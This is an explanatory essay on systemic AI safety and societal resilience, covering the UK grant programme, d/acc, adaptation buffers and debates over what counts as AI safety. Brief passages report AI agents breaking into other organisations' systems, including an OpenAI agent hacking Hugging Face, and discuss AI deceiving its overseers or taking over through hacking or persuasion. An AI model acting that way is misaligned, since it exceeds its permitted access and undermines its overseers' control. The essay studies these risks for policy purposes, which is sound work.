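The UK government's Systemic AI Safety Grants are the clearest record of what a government chose to fund as systemic safety. Research that produces exploits can help attackers, but the grants carried little of that risk because most of the projects study how people and institutions cope with AI.

### From 300 applications to 20 projects

Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced the programme at an international AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. She offered up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives the example of a project to limit the spread of fake images by acting on the platforms that carry them rather than the models that generate them.

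Before these grants, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had concentrated on the models. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains that the risks from AI also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021, but AISI invited proposals from any field, whether or not they used ML.

The programme still allowed for work on the older idea of using AI for cyberdefence. When applications opened, the AI Security Institute explained that tests of a model can show whether it helps with cyberattacks, while systemic research can examine how vulnerable important infrastructure is and how to protect it, including with AI.

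AISI planned to start with about 20 small projects and fund larger ones later. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, and the rest of the money was to follow in further phases. The £4 million was enough for 20 grants of £200,000.

More than 300 groups applied. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut these to a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The institute chose the final 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000 for about a year's work.

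### What the projects study

This table sorts the 20 projects by their titles, though some would fit in more than one row:

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and competition among AI agents | 3 | AI agents in telecoms networks (Leeds) |
| Security of AI systems | 2 | Confidential processing of requests to AI models (Imperial College London) |
| Hospitals, courts, finance, transport and hazardous industry | 5 | Oversight of language models in clinics (Newton's Tree) |
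| Workers and public services | 3 | Skills for countering AI risks at work (Queen Mary) |
| Public information | 2 | Disinformation after security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Privacy | 2 | Models that work out where a photo was taken (Southampton) |
| Accountability and learning from incidents | 2 | Investigating AI incidents (Nottingham) |
| How AI makes choices | 1 | Decisions between options that are hard to compare (Oxford) |

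Of the three strands in the 2022 texts, cooperative AI was the best represented among the grants. The two security projects relate to cyberdefence, but they seem to protect AI systems and their users' data rather than search ordinary software for flaws. The Imperial project, for example, aims to divide the processing into compartments, which might limit what an attacker could steal after breaking into a server like the one running Triton. No project appears to build forecasting tools for leaders or AI that finds and patches software flaws.

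One of the public-information projects does use AI as a remedy. Researchers at Oxford, McGill and the Canadian institute Mila proposed AI agents that help people judge whether information is reliable, much like the fact-checking tools in Hendrycks's textbook. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* contrasts systemic safety with "model safety", which tries to make the models themselves safer. The Oxford project on hard choices seems closer to model safety, because it is about how AI makes decisions.

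Most of the other projects are about *societal resilience*, a society's ability to avoid, absorb and recover from harm caused by AI. ML is part of the remedy in the 2021 proposal, whereas most of these projects address dangers that come from AI itself. For example, if nurses stop questioning an AI system's advice, the remedy might be a training course.

AISI could choose only from the proposals it received, so the lack of projects on patching or forecasting doesn't prove that it thought these topics unimportant. The grants may also have been too small to attract ambitious engineering projects. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge alone, each team had $135,000 to spend on computing and language models, about half the value of a UK grant.

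The AI Security Institute also works on cyberdefence under "cyber misuse", which its *Our Research Agenda* treats separately from societal resilience. This work covers the offence–defence balance and ways to give defenders better access to AI.

### False news in a crisis

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used its grant to study false information after events such as terrorist attacks (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*). Sam Stockwell and two colleagues published their report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, in February 2026.

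False or misleading material involving AI accompanied at least 15 major crises around the world between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. One was the aftermath of the 2024 murders in the English town of Southport. Regent's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (2026) reports that AI generated some of the false news that spread online. The website that first published a false name for the suspect was a business its owners ran to make money.

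xAI's chatbot Grok described a genuine police video of a protest as fake, and the claim received two million views, according to Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. Grok also treated a deepfake image of the Bondi Beach shooting as real.

Stockwell and colleagues recommended that chatbots warn users not to rely on their answers while an incident is unfolding. They also wanted the government to have a response plan for AI-related falsehoods. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports their view that existing plans can't cope with the speed and scale of the problem.

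The 15 crises show that such material is common, but not how much harm it does. A person could have invented the false name in Southport without AI, and it might have spread just as far. AI may have mattered mainly by making a fake news site cheap enough to run for profit. The recommendations are easier to test. During the next incident, a chatbot company could show the warning to a random half of its users and later ask both halves which false claims they believed.

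### Selfish agents in large groups

Yali Du of King's College London won a grant to study how groups of AI agents cooperate. She has since co-written *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests much larger groups than the earlier experiments with lakes and markets. The paper credits a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which helped AISI run the programme. It doesn't name the programme, but the topic and project leader match, so the AISI grant probably funded this work.

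The researchers asked three small models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for simple games. They told the models to serve the whole group in half the cases and to be selfish in the other half. Each model then turned its own strategies into programs. A program can play many games without running the model again, and a developer can read it before anyone uses it.

In one game, every player has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. The fund is doubled and split equally among all players. In a group of four, each player ends the round with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gets back only half of that unit (2 ÷ 4), so each player always ends up with 0.5 more by keeping it.

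Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom had chosen a model and told it to be selfish or to serve the group. After several games, each user compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. The simulation repeated this 2,000 times. The table shows how well the groups did by the end, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best:

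| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Prevent a disaster, which takes half of the group | 57% | 23% |
| Share a resource that grows back | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups probably do better because a few of them consist entirely of cooperative agents by chance. If half of all users choose cooperation, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. The all-cooperative groups do very well, so other users copy them.

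The incentive to keep the unit also grows with the size of the group. With 64 players, someone who pays a unit into the fund gets back about 0.03 of a unit, so keeping it is worth an extra 0.97 instead of 0.5. People who copied their most successful neighbours might end up just as selfish. The poor results for large groups therefore come partly from the games and the copying, and better models would not necessarily eliminate them.

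Other results depended more on which model was used. When every user told Google's Gemini model to serve the group, groups of 64 still achieved only about half of the possible benefit from the shared resource. The other two models did well under the same conditions. But Gemini coped best with selfish users in the common-fund game, so a developer can't assume that a model that cooperates in one game will cooperate in another.

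The agents also couldn't communicate or recognise one another, so they couldn't use most of the remedies that work for people. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks rather than a forecast, and suggest testing whether reputations or communication would help.

It is hard to say how much of this research the grant made possible. The King's team had already used a similar method on the prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, January 2025), which came out before the awards. The team might have gone on to study larger groups anyway, perhaps more slowly.

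### What became of the second phase

AISI planned to use the results of the first projects to decide which larger ones to fund. That second phase seems not to have happened, at least under its original name. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a broader scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025. Shortlisted applicants for the first programme were still preparing their budgets that January, so the new fund could hardly have drawn on their results.

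The Challenge Fund also covers cyberattacks, misuse and the protection of AI models against manipulation. Its grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, no larger than the first ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) offered more for alignment research, with funding of up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*. That programme had closed to applications by August 2026, when AISI expected to run further academic grant programmes but didn't say what they would cover.

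Meanwhile, societal resilience became part of AISI's own research. Its agenda, which techUK (2025) dates to May 2025, calls this a new activity for that year. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a team that tracks how people use advanced AI, measures who is most vulnerable and tests possible remedies. The team chose four priorities:

- people relying too much on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid;
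- emotional dependence on AI companions;
- fraud and other crime;
- financial instability caused by AI agents that react to one another.

This list is quite different from the subjects of the 20 projects. Emotional dependence and fraud don't appear in any of the project titles. Many of the projects are about public information, jobs, health care and justice, which are now among the wider risks that the team is "interested in monitoring".

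The Challenge Fund has paid for work on the first priority. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, draws on accounts from people who discussed cybersecurity and the resilience of their systems. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience.

AISI has a practical reason to continue this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models before release, so its tests depend on the companies' goodwill. Researchers do not need early access to a model to study how a hospital or power company uses AI, though they need that organisation to cooperate.

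### How to judge the grants

The AI Safety Institute set out to judge the first phase mainly by whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants and whether they helped researchers reach a shared understanding of systemic AI safety. These were reasonable aims for one-year projects, but a programme could achieve both without making any hospital or court safer. The first aim is also hard to judge if nobody awarded the larger grants.

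To find out whether a project reduced a risk, researchers would have to study what happens after people adopt its recommendations. For the project on AI in clinics, they could compare clinics that adopt the project's methods with similar clinics that don't, measuring how often staff catch a model's mistakes. This would probably take longer than a year and cost more than £200,000.

It would be easier to find out how much research the grants added. AISI turned down 62 of the 82 shortlisted proposals, and someone could check how many of those projects went ahead with other money. If most did, the grants probably added little. The comparison would be imperfect, because AISI presumably chose the strongest proposals, which were also the most likely to be funded elsewhere. The Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, but applicants have an obvious reason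 to claim this about their own projects.

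## From systemic safety to defensive accelerationism and societal defence

The UK grants were one example of a wider change. From 2023, several writers argued that society should prepare for dangerous technology as well as try to make it safer. By September 2026, OpenAI alone had promised $1 billion for such work.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay proposing *defensive accelerationism* (d/acc), the view that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. The name plays on "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. Buterin shared some of its enthusiasm but wanted people to be choosier about what they build.

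His essay covered four kinds of defence:

- *Physical defence* keeps people alive when large systems fail. For example, satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- *Biological defence* includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many countries could make for themselves.
- *Cyber defence* includes secure chips, and cryptography that lets people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing their names.
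- *Information defence* helps people judge what is true. On the social network X, for example, Community Notes adds a correction to a post if users with different political views approve of it.

It is easier to agree on who the attacker is in cyber defence than in information defence. Someone who empties your bank account is clearly a thief, but when two politicians accuse each other of lying, people may disagree about which one is the attacker.

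The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin argues in *d/acc* (2025) that a central authority can itself be dangerous. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He also thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who can't protect themselves may accept a strong ruler who never gives the power back.

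Buterin wants tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. An air filter clearly qualifies, since a terrorist gains little from owning one. A program that finds software flaws is a harder case because, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it may help attackers before it helps defenders.

The criticism that Buterin found most convincing was that AI may advance too quickly for this plan. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, people may also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He replied in 2025 with two proposals. The first was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but a hospital with two technicians might be unable to do so.

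The second proposal, for use if liability wasn't enough, was a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Buterin considered both proposals temporary, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. He thought people should use the extra time to build defences against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking, releasing a plague or persuading people to trust it.

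### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) asked instead how society can reduce the harm from a dangerous AI capability that already exists and is available to people. They compared this to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. Once the capability has spread, harm develops in three stages: someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. People can intervene before each stage.

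One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. The measures in this table are theirs, but the numbers are invented:

| Step | Example | Without the measure | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Countries cooperate to catch cyberterrorists | 10 attacks in a decade | 5 attacks |
| Defend | Grid operators use AI to find and patch flaws | 20% cause a blackout | 10% |
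| Remedy | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers practise restarting the grid | 50 deaths per blackout | 25 deaths |
| Expected deaths in the decade | | 100 | 12.5 |

Each measure only halves its part of the problem, but together they prevent seven-eighths of the deaths. Backup power would also help in a storm, even if no one ever used AI to attack the grid.

The third step may fail for the worst dangers. If a society has handed too many decisions to AI, Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing harmful systems from decision-making roles, which works only if people still have the power to do it. They also warn that adaptation may not prevent harm, and that developers shouldn't treat it as permission to release risky models.

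### How much time restriction can buy

A capability becomes harder to keep scarce as it gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

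The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained what this means for policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. To watch the most advanced models, a government can focus on a few large developers. But to stop anyone from getting a model that can help a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. She was replying to a paper in which Hendrycks and two others argued for keeping such models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

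Toner's alternative is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers by recognising earlier that a capability is coming. Governments and companies should use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, build defensive software and stockpile protective equipment. She thought the buffer for biological weapons had begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

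The length of a buffer greatly affects how many systems can be patched before it ends. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming chip. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most in their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Suppose developers released patches for every known flaw on the first day, and half of all systems installed them within 100 days, as Lohn and Jackson estimated. If half of the remaining systems then installed them every 100 days, about 44% of systems would still be unpatched after four months, compared with fewer than 1% after two years.

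Four more months would reduce that 44% to about 19%. Even a short delay can therefore help, provided people use it to install patches. Toner favours limited delays for this reason, but she doubts the approach would be enough if AI advanced very fast. She also doesn't offer it as a solution to AI systems that try to take control themselves.

### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject long-term restriction more firmly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. Because experts disagree deeply about this, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their view is wrong.

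They sort resilience measures into four groups. One protects democratic foundations such as a free press. Another builds knowledge and skill, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. A third covers direct defences, such as early-warning systems and help for software makers who want to use AI to find flaws. They expect all of these measures to be useful whatever happens with AI.

The fourth group includes open models and competition among AI companies and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they cautiously recommend them for now. They fear that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few models. One flaw could then affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

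In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has already adapted to tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Fuzzers, for example, have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. But when a fuzzer finds a crash, a person still has to work out the attack, whereas the newest AI systems can also write the exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

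They also try to explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the president can often act alone and the companies bear most of the cost.

### How the proposals compare with the one from 2021

| Proposal | Who acts | Main hazards | Effect on AI progress | Sign of success |
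|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | ML researchers | Insecure software, leaders' misjudgements | Redirects some research | Better detectors, patches and forecasts |
| Buterin | Inventors, companies, open-source projects | War, disease, hacking, deception, concentrated power | Speeds up defence, with a pause in reserve | People can protect themselves without a central authority |
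| Bernardi and colleagues | Governments, industry, non-profits | Misuse, accidents, loss of control | Takes it as given | Less harm from the same AI |
| Toner | Governments, infrastructure operators, companies | Misuse by terrorists and hackers | Briefly delays the spread of some models | Defences are ready before a capability spreads |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many independent bodies | Misuse, accidents, inequality, concentrated power | Encourages wide use | Shocks do less damage |

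Researchers following the 2021 proposal could judge a project by a test score. The later proposals need hospitals, power companies and legislatures to act, and the proposals' success is much harder to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests first defining the outcome that matters and the capacities that should produce it, then designing measurements for them.

Some of these writers influenced one another directly. Bernardi and colleagues cite Buterin's 2023 essay when they recommend defensive AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite Bernardi and colleagues. Buterin credited an older idea from effective altruism, *differential technology development*, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

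The link to the 2021 paper is weaker. Bernardi and colleagues cite later work by Hendrycks but not that paper. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook and Buterin both recommend cleaner indoor air, but anyone who studied airborne disease after Covid might have done the same. The 2021 proposal therefore seems to be an earlier, similar idea rather than the source of these programmes.

### Who is paying

OpenAI and its non-profit foundation have made some of the largest promises. The foundation appointed Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, to lead its work on AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Zaremba wrote that the early OpenAI team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but that the foundation now considered alignment only one part of the problem.

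The foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants, over ten times what the UK had offered for systemic safety. The grants cover biological defence, cyberdefence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The cyberdefence money is meant mostly for organisations that can't afford to protect themselves. Zaremba named no recipients and had no results to report yet.

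On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* separately promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company had faced more scrutiny since its AI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

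A billion dollars of subsidised access isn't the same as a billion dollars in cash. If a company sells a water utility a $100,000 subscription for $10,000, it could count the discount as a $90,000 contribution, even if running the model costs the company far less. The utility may still benefit a lot, but it can't spend the $90,000 on another technician.

Smaller projects have also received money. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants. One was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which planned an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, created a programme called "def/acc", which 80,000 Hours advertised to listeners before an interview with Buterin.

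The AI Cyber Challenge has produced more results so far, including patches for real flaws. Bernardi and colleagues cite it as an example of preparing for a capability before it spreads. Buterin also lists progress in open-source vaccines, Community Notes and prediction markets, but people were working on all three before he coined the term d/acc, so it is hard to tell from them what the movement has added.

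### Can defence keep up in biology?

A software company can send a patch around the world in minutes, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because even the best computer security won't stop a biological virus.

The best reply is that some defences work against almost any airborne disease. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus, and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number, and the 60% who follow the advice pass on only a fifth of their usual number of infections, the average falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.52, or 0.78, and the outbreak shrinks without a vaccine. Without the filters, the average would be 1.56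 and the outbreak would keep growing.

This works only if the filters are already in place, and refitting a country's buildings would probably take much longer than an adaptation buffer of a few months. Filters would also do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

Attackers face delays too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. In their 2025 essay, they went further and argued that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the same defences work either way. This argument leaves out the number of attackers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the defences, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

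### Decentralised tools in the wrong hands

Decentralisation protects people from a bad government or company, but it also gives dangerous tools to more people. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used models anyone can download to make sexual images of others without their consent. The 2026 attacks that used open security frameworks are another example.

Buterin replies that a central authority may be just as dangerous, because he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. His pause would apply to everyone equally, because all the chips would need the same signatures. But it would give three international bodies the power to switch off most of the world's AI, which is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of decentralisation.

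It would help to distinguish tools by how risky they are to spread. Air filters, virus tests and finished patches carry little risk, while agents that write exploits carry a lot. A supporter of d/acc can consistently want the former to be free to everyone and accept temporary limits on the agents.

### When "defensive" becomes a label

Almost any AI company can say its newest model helps defenders. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* used the phrase "defensive acceleration" for a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to its biology model. Buterin had already complained that some people using his label openly described their work as offence.

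His definition requires technology to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. A model that is safe only while the company chooses its users well doesn't meet that standard. The programme fits Toner's argument better because it gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on what they build before others have similar models.

Funders could make the label harder to misuse by stating in advance what a programme should change. A programme for hospitals might aim to have 90% of them install critical patches within 30 days, and publish the figure each year. If only the number of hospitals using the company's model rises, the programme has increased the use of AI without showing that anyone is safer.

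## Whether this work should count as AI safety

Researchers and companies both have reason to call their projects "AI safety", since the label can attract grants and attention. But people who argue over the label are often arguing about different questions: whether the work reduces a risk from AI, whether it should get money donated for AI safety, and whether it is AI safety research. A better lock for a room of servers that hold a model's weights reduces a risk from AI, because a thief could misuse the weights. But it would be a poor use of AI safety donations, because the company would buy it anyway, and hardly anyone would call making the lock AI safety research.

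Whether this work reduces risk, whether safety funders should pay for it and whether it should be called AI safety are separate questions. The label still has consequences, because the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts, as *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out.

### Arguments for a broad definition

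Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that a project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They reject the narrower idea that the field is about catastrophes from future AI, because it arbitrarily leaves out harms such as bias and loss of privacy. On their definition, a team that builds a program that finds security flaws to stop the theft of model weights is doing AI safety research, but a bank that builds the same program to stop ordinary thieves is not. A funder therefore can't use the definition to judge which project does more good.

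Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A phishing email, meant to trick someone into opening a dangerous link, can read like an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

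They make this claim mainly about misuse and allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts several of their points but objects to any blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, which seems right. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into live systems while looking up public data, and either better training or better-protected systems could have prevented the break-ins.

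Safety engineers in other industries expect an assessment to cover a system's surroundings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on the most advanced general models, which considers, for instance, whether a model could evade human control. Cyberdefence for a whole society fits neither description well, because it changes the surroundings in which AI systems operate rather than the systems themselves.

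In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues included both kinds of work by treating their research areas as layers of defence. Engineers often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

A calculation in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) helps explain why a second layer is valuable. For a 55% chance that a million runs of an AI operation cause no catastrophe, each run must be about 99.99994% safe. If a separate layer outside the model stops 99% of failures, the model needs to be only about 99.994% safe, so it can fail 100 times as often. The second layer helps much less if the same weakness defeats both layers. For example, a model that can deceive its developers may also be able to deceive the people who guard the network.

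### Is misalignment the real problem?

An engineer from the oil and gas industry reviewed the ML Safety Course soon after it opened, in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer liked the idea of layers but thought that the main problem in ML safety is that an AI system can learn a goal in training that turns out to be wrong in use. So the reviewer couldn't see how cyberdefence would align AI with human values, or how good forecasts would make ML safer. The reviewer also doubted that AI would solve problems in game theory any better than economists do.

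Woodside, who helped make the course, replied to some of this in comments on the review, arguing that keeping attackers from stealing or taking over a model is itself a layer of defence. This is a good answer on cyberdefence, at least for the security of AI companies.

Woodside did not answer the doubt about forecasting. The doubt about cooperation applies to only part of the field. Some researchers hope that AI will help design better institutions, but the experiments with lakes, markets and clinics study how AI agents themselves behave.

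Critch takes nearly the opposite view to the reviewer. Alignment research usually deals with one AI system serving one person or institution, and Critch thinks this won't be enough to prevent AI risks on the scale of human extinction. It could even make matters worse, because companies would release powerful systems sooner and governments would have less time to agree on treaties. Critch gave ten research areas "entirely subjective" scores out of ten:

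| Research area | Help in preventing extinction-scale risks | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models reach decisions) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
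| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Critch didn't score cyberdefense or forecasting. The area Critch scored that is closest to cooperative AI is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together by trial and error. It scored only 2 because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-acting machines, and machines that cooperate very well with one another might leave people out.

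Two years later, Hendrycks and Woodside gave cooperative AI their top score for importance, but this conflicts with Critch's judgement less than it seems to. Critch thought the most helpful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise wanted to avoid research that merely makes agents better at games.

Critch's main argument for technical work is that governments find it easier to demand something from companies once researchers have shown it is possible. This argument could also support systemic safety. For instance, a rule that software makers must fix serious flaws within a week is easier to defend now that AI can write many patches in under an hour.

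### The 2022 ratings after four years

Hendrycks and Woodside rated each strand's neglect and tractability out of three. A top score for neglect meant that hardly anyone was working on the strand, and a top score for tractability meant that progress looked fairly easy.

| Strand | Importance, neglect, tractability | Their reasons for the last two | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2, 3, 3 | Security researchers lacked computing power, but existing ML methods would do | Large companies and governments pay for it, and AI finds flaws faster than people fix them |
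| Leaders' decision-making | 2, 3, 2 | Few people cared about forecasting, and it was well beyond current models | The best systems match expert forecasters, but hardly anyone has tested them with leaders |
| Cooperative AI | 3, 3, 1 | Few researchers worked on it, and experiments were especially difficult | Language models make experiments easy to run, but small changes in wording alter the results |

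The neglect rating of three for cyberdefence has become the least accurate of the ratings. It is now plainly wrong, since OpenAI alone has promised defenders $1 billion in support. This strengthens the objection that markets and security agencies will pay for the work without help from safety funders. Critch used the same reasoning to give low scores to research on how systems handle unfamiliar conditions, because companies need that research to sell their products.

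But companies have less reason to pay to fix free software that volunteers maintain, and its backlog of unpatched flaws kept growing in 2026.

A funder therefore has to consider what would happen without its money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better flaw finder for a large cloud company would reduce risk by 10 points, but there is a 95% chance that someone else would fund it. A grant would then reduce risk by only 0.5 points on average. Paying people to check patches for volunteers might reduce risk by only 3 points, but if that project has a 40% chance of other funding, a grant would reduce risk by 1.8 points on average. The patch-checking grant is the better use of money, even though the project itself is less valuable.

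The importance rating for cyberdefence may now be too low, because it predates the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems on their own.

A tractability rating of three would now be fair for forecasting if the goal is accuracy. Accuracy is no longer neglected, since xAI and Google DeepMind both have systems near the top of the rankings. Research on whether ministers make better decisions with these systems is still rare. The importance rating has held up better, because Hendrycks and Woodside expected better judgement to help people develop and use AI well, but not to solve any fundamental safety problem.

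When the neglect rating for cooperative AI came out, a reader disputed it, noting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. The rating could still be right, because many of those papers probably tried to improve performance rather than prevent disasters. The tractability rating of one is harder to defend now that researchers can run hundreds of trials with language models. Turning the results into safer products is still difficult, so a rating of two seems about right.

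### How surveyed experts rank the research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, asked a wider range of experts for similar ratings between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*).

The respondents chose the fields they knew, then rated research areas within them on two scales from one to five. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas, out of 105, that had enough answers. These are some of the areas closest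 to systemic safety:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI's cyber skills | 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Tests of how agents interact | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Security of groups of agents | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Preventing collusion | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 5–7 |
| Protecting model weights | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
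| Incentives for agents to cooperate | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Human–AI collaboration | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 4–5 |

All six areas in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 18, while the three in its cooperative AI category ranked 56th, 57th and 64th. The respondents apparently thought it more urgent to find out how groups of agents fail than to design ways for them to cooperate. But different people may have rated the two categories, which could explain part of the gap.

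Too few people gave ratings for the exact ranks to mean much. If one of the four people who rated the importance of cyber tests had scored it one point lower, that area would have dropped from fifth to joint eighth. Raters may also favour their own field. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough direction only.

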